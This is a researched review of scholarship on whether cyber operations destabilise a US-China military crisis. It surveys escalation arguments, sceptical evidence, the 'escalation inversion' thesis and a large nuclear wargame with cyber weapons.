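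Ordinary spying may have become less provocative. In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal expected both governments to treat cyber espionage as a constant and react less to each other's complaints. He worried more about a crisis, in which China would probably keep spying and might also use disruptive attacks to send a signal. The United States could misread the signal and respond with kinetic force.

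The two countries have not agreed on rules that would reduce this risk. Brennan (2025), in *Advancing a Restraint-Focused Cyber Strategy in the Indo-Pacific*, still found no widely accepted norms for what states may do in cyberspace. By then, American policy emphasized disrupting opponents and building offensive capacity.

Unofficial contacts have been more durable. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* draws on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. It recommends regular communication between the two sides' operational military units. An American commander who discovered an intruder during a crisis could then ask a Chinese counterpart about it before acting, but would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

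## How have other scholars answered, and what does the evidence show?

The most detailed direct reply to Gompert and Libicki is Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham's *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*. It cites the 2014 article among works that expect cyber weapons to make a US-Chinese crisis less stable, alongside Adam Segal's 2019 chapter on American cyber operations in a confrontation with China and an essay by Ariel Levite and the former PLA colonel Lyu Jinghua. Together these works give four reasons to worry: spying looks like preparation for an attack, commanders may want to use their forces before their networks fail, hackers may damage a network by accident, and a victim may blame the wrong country.

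Buchanan and Cunningham called existing analysis of how preparation contributes to escalation between the United States and China "relatively superficial", and cited a single page of the 2014 article as an example. They did not say its conclusion was wrong. Most of the other evidence comes from general research on cyber conflict, which tests the same idea but was not written as a reply to the article.

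### What happens when a government finds an intruder

The United States and China had not had a military crisis since they began developing offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so Buchanan and Cunningham looked for indirect evidence of whether either government had noticed the danger of a misread intrusion and done anything about it. They read leaders' statements, military doctrine and rules for approving operations, and examined how each country organised its hackers and how the two governments communicated. They also considered four ways leaders might react to finding an intruder during a crisis.

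| Pathway | How leaders see the intrusion | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent escalation | A serious threat | Use force because of it |
| Deliberate escalation | A tolerable threat | Use force because they also have political or military reasons to |
| Bluster | No serious threat, even if it is preparation for an attack | Hold back |
| Countervailing incentives | A serious threat | Hold back because the stakes are too low or a war would go badly |

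Only inadvertent escalation makes the technology itself a cause of war. Leaders might strike to avoid fighting later with damaged networks, or because an intrusion seems to confirm what they already suspect about the enemy's plans. Emotion may also affect their decisions. The political scientist Rose McDermott argues that anger makes people more willing to take risks and retaliate, while fear makes them more inclined to negotiate.

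Like Solar Sunrise, the Moonlight Maze intrusions of 1998 and 1999 alarmed American officials. Russian hackers had entered unclassified American networks to spy, but the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". By 2012 the government had rules for this kind of risk. A secret directive signed by President Obama required presidential approval for any cyber operation, including spying and preparation, that was likely to have significant consequences. After the Trump administration loosened the rules, US Cyber Command argued that its more aggressive operations would not provoke armed retaliation.

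Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the PLA had comparable procedures for a misread intrusion. Chinese writers had paid more attention to other dangers, such as the PLA's own hackers attacking without authorisation or North Korean hackers starting a war. Some also doubted the Western argument. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, wrote that states under cyber attack do not inevitably assume the worst. Other Chinese experts objected that the fear of instability rested on deduction, not evidence, which is a fair criticism of the 2014 article.

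Both governments might therefore enter a crisis expecting their intrusions to cause no trouble, the Americans because they think they can manage the risk and the Chinese because they have not thought much about it. But the PLA's silence could mean either that it overlooked the danger or that it considered the danger and judged it small. Buchanan and Cunningham thought an oversight more likely, and concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation was unproven but could not safely be dismissed.

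They had chosen the US-Chinese case because any effect of cyber weapons should be easiest to see there. Finding no clear support counts somewhat against Gompert and Libicki, but not heavily, because the Chinese sources were old and scarce, and doctrine is a poor guide to what frightened leaders would do. Past Chinese restraint is also weak evidence, because for most of that period China would have lost a conventional war with the United States and so had enough reason not to start one over a hacked network.

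### The case for doubt

Sceptics think cyber attacks are too weak, slow and uncertain to start wars. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* summarises the work of Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who call cyber attacks "imperfect tools of escalation". Their reasons, which resemble Libicki's, are that attacks take a long time to prepare, do limited damage and reveal the flaws they exploit. In the earlier illustration, sceptics would put the threshold for striking first close to 75%, its level without any cyber attack.

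Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness compiled the largest dataset supporting this view, a collection of cyber incidents between rival states. They found that rivals usually responded only to lower-level incidents, tit for tat, and that cyber operations were not associated with escalation to a crisis or war.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider also found that the Americans they surveyed were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after a conventional or nuclear one, even when the damage was the same. They asked how the United States should respond to an attack on one of its power plants, and varied the means the attacker used.

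Cyber attacks might even give leaders an alternative to force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems instead. Iran did not respond violently. The example is useful because a real president faced real pressure to act, but Iran was far weaker than the United States and had its own reasons to avoid war.

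The political scientist Joshua Rovner applied the sceptical argument to China in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once?* (2024). He argued that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should use few people and resources, but a serious attack on a sophisticated military needs a large organisation to gather intelligence, choose targets and write code. He added that defenders have to watch criminals and several foreign governments at once in peacetime, but in a crisis they can concentrate on one enemy and set up backup systems.

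Rovner suspected that such difficulties might explain why Chinese hackers had turned to civilian infrastructure. He compared this with American bombing in the Second World War, which began with precision raids on German industry and expanded to bombing large areas once bombs proved inaccurate and air defences deadly. He doubted that blackouts would make Americans abandon a war in Asia, and thought Americans might demand revenge.

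Rovner's argument is stronger on whether cyber attacks would win a war than on whether they could help start one. He acknowledged that Chinese strategists might not share his doubts and might discover the limits of their weapons only once the fighting began. He also quoted an American intelligence assessment from early 2024 that China would consider aggressive cyber operations against American infrastructure and military assets if it believed a major conflict was imminent. If that is right, China might launch a pre-emptive cyber attack even if the results later proved disappointing.

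AI could weaken the objection that cyber attacks take too long to prepare. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advised governments to expect attackers to use AI that can plan and carry out cyber operations. If such systems cut months of reconnaissance to days, a government could prepare an attack after a crisis had begun, and its opponent would have less warning. The attack might still do limited damage. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game about Chinese attacks on American transport and the AI systems that increasingly run it, China disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days while railways and airports kept working. AI may also give the two countries something new to fight over. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) uses game theory to model their race to build AI with broadly human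 abilities. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the basic model ends in mutual sabotage, and allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, so they describe incentives rather than predict what either government will do.

### Peacetime evidence and crisis behaviour

Almost none of the sceptical evidence comes from a crisis between great powers, which is its obvious weakness. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, pointed out that no crisis between nuclear-armed equals had ever involved cyber operations. He reviewed the disputes in the data on cyber rivals and found that none included a crisis as scholars define it. Even in a standard collection of military disputes, only 23% did. The data show that states can hack each other for years without going to war,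 but not what they would do if they already expected war.

Michael Fischerkeller had helped develop the theory behind the more aggressive American cyber policy, and he thought everyday hacking below the level of armed conflict was fairly safe. But he objected to using the same evidence to recommend cyber attacks as "offramps", or ways out of a crisis.

He also criticised an experiment that Jensen and Valeriano had used to support that recommendation. They put participants in a crisis between rivals and asked whether they wanted to calm it, respond in proportion or escalate. Participants saw their options only after answering, and some of these were cyber operations that the researchers had already labelled as calming. The experiment could show that people who want to avoid a war favour cyber options but, as Jensen and Valeriano acknowledged, not how the other side would react to them.

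Fischerkeller thought that if an attack spread further than intended, a victim in a crisis would be less likely to believe that the spread was accidental. He was especially wary of attacks whose effects the attacker can reverse. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argued that a government gains the advantage in a crisis by leaving its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster. A reversible attack suggests that the attacker wants a way out, which may encourage the opponent to press harder.

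This argument is more convincing about bargaining than about pre-emption. A government that thinks its rival is looking for a way out has less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to strike first. The danger for crisis stability is that the government might instead mistake a reversible attack for the start of a war.

Some older wargames suggest that officials understand this danger. The US Naval War College ran six crisis games between 2011 and 2016 with American government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after using conventional weapons. Many said they feared escalation, even to nuclear war. In Gompert and Libicki's first route to war, cyber attacks come before missiles, so the games are evidence against that route, at least for the American side. However, the players waited because they thought cyber attacks were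 dangerous.

### How the same weapon can calm and destabilise

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis tried to reconcile these findings by asking when cyber weapons are dangerous. They argued that in quiet times a cyber attack lets leaders respond to a provocation without killing anyone, as Trump did with Iran, which they called "pressure release". In an acute crisis, when leaders think war is likely anyway, the same weapon becomes tempting for a surprise attack, as in Libicki's Taiwan scenario. They called this reversal the "escalation inversion".

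They found the survey by Kreps and Schneider less reassuring than most sceptics did. If Americans would not take a surprise cyber attack very seriously, an adversary has more reason to try one, and could then misjudge how the American government, as opposed to the public, would respond. The strategist Lawrence Freedman objects to the idea of a decisive first blow because hackers cannot occupy territory and the victim may fight back with conventional weapons while it repairs its networks.

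Healey and Jervis also worried that cyber conflict might become severe enough to cause a crisis by itself, and that other kinds of crisis might become more common and push states towards bolder attacks. They pointed to the growth of the United States' central cyber force from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018, and to increasingly destructive attacks over the same period. This is good evidence that cyber conflict has intensified, but the inversion itself is still a deduction, because nobody has observed an acute crisis in which it could occur.

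Healey and Jervis's argument explains how both the sceptics and Gompert and Libicki could be right. The sceptics' data come mostly from conditions in which Healey and Jervis expect cyber weapons to calm tensions, while the 2014 article is about a crisis.

### Railways and the choice to go to war

Healey and Jervis compared cyber weapons with the mobilisation timetables of 1914, a comparison Francis Gavin had examined in his 2017 chapter on crisis instability. Armies reached the front by rail, and a country that mobilised late risked being attacked before its troops had assembled. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so once Russia began mobilising, Germany had limited time to act. On this account, railways left leaders too little time for diplomacy.

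But Europe's armies had also depended on railways during earlier crises that did not lead to a general war. Railways allowed but did not require Germany's plan for a two-front war, which began with a rapid attack in the west. The German timetable was urgent because the generals had written that plan and their government had accepted it.

Caitlin Talmadge reached a similar conclusion from historical cases. She argued that new weapons mostly enable or accelerate pressures to escalate that come from a state's policies and military doctrine. Buchanan and Cunningham cite her work as a challenge to the idea of inadvertent escalation. Her argument is consistent with the 2014 article, because Gompert and Libicki thought US and Chinese strategy made a crisis unstable even without cyber warfare. If she is right, limits on hacking would leave much of the danger in place as long as both militaries still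 planned to strike early.

### A game with 580 players

The largest experiment on these questions is a wargame about nuclear weapons, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It had 580 players in 115 teams, and its sites included American universities and locations in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% of the players were American, and most had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state facing an equally powerful neighbour. In the milder scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took control of it. In the more severe one, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

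The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and whether it learned that the enemy had the same weapon against it. Teams then wrote a plan, choosing from 16 types of action, and players explained their reasons in a survey.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Cyber attack on nuclear command, severe scenario | Nuclear attack, severe scenario |
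|---|---|---|---|
| Had the weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon, vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No weapon, vulnerable | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row below | 0% |
| No weapon, not vulnerable | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row above | 0% |

Vulnerability did not make teams strike first with nuclear weapons. Many players said it made them more cautious because they were not sure their own weapons would work. Teams that had a cyber weapon behaved more aggressively, even though the researchers had warned them that its effects might not last. Nearly a third of the teams without one planned a cyberattack anyway.

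The teams' confidence also extended to other weapons. In the severe scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned no cyber attack. Schneider and colleagues saw this as support for Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that a state with a secret cyber advantage is tempted to use other forces before the advantage disappears.

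This supports Gompert and Libicki's argument that a government might strike because it expects to blind its enemy, but it gives much less support to the idea that a government would strike because it fears being blinded. But vulnerable teams did take other risks. Some authorized junior commanders to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate launches, and one told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyber attack on the command system succeeded.

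The differences in nuclear use rest on few cases, since only 9% of teams, or about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the severe scenario. The cyber weapon was deliberately stronger than a real one would probably be, which may be why these players were much keener on cyber attacks than the officials in the Naval War College games. Those officials also played under different rules.

The game has more basic limits as a test of the 2014 article. In the severe scenario the enemy had already invaded, so teams were not deciding whether to start a conventional war. Teams also had no live opponent, so a spiral of mutual suspicion could not develop. And the fictional states were equals, unlike China and the United States. When the researchers asked players how they would have treated a stronger or a weaker enemy, at least 40% said in each case that they would have used cyber operations more.
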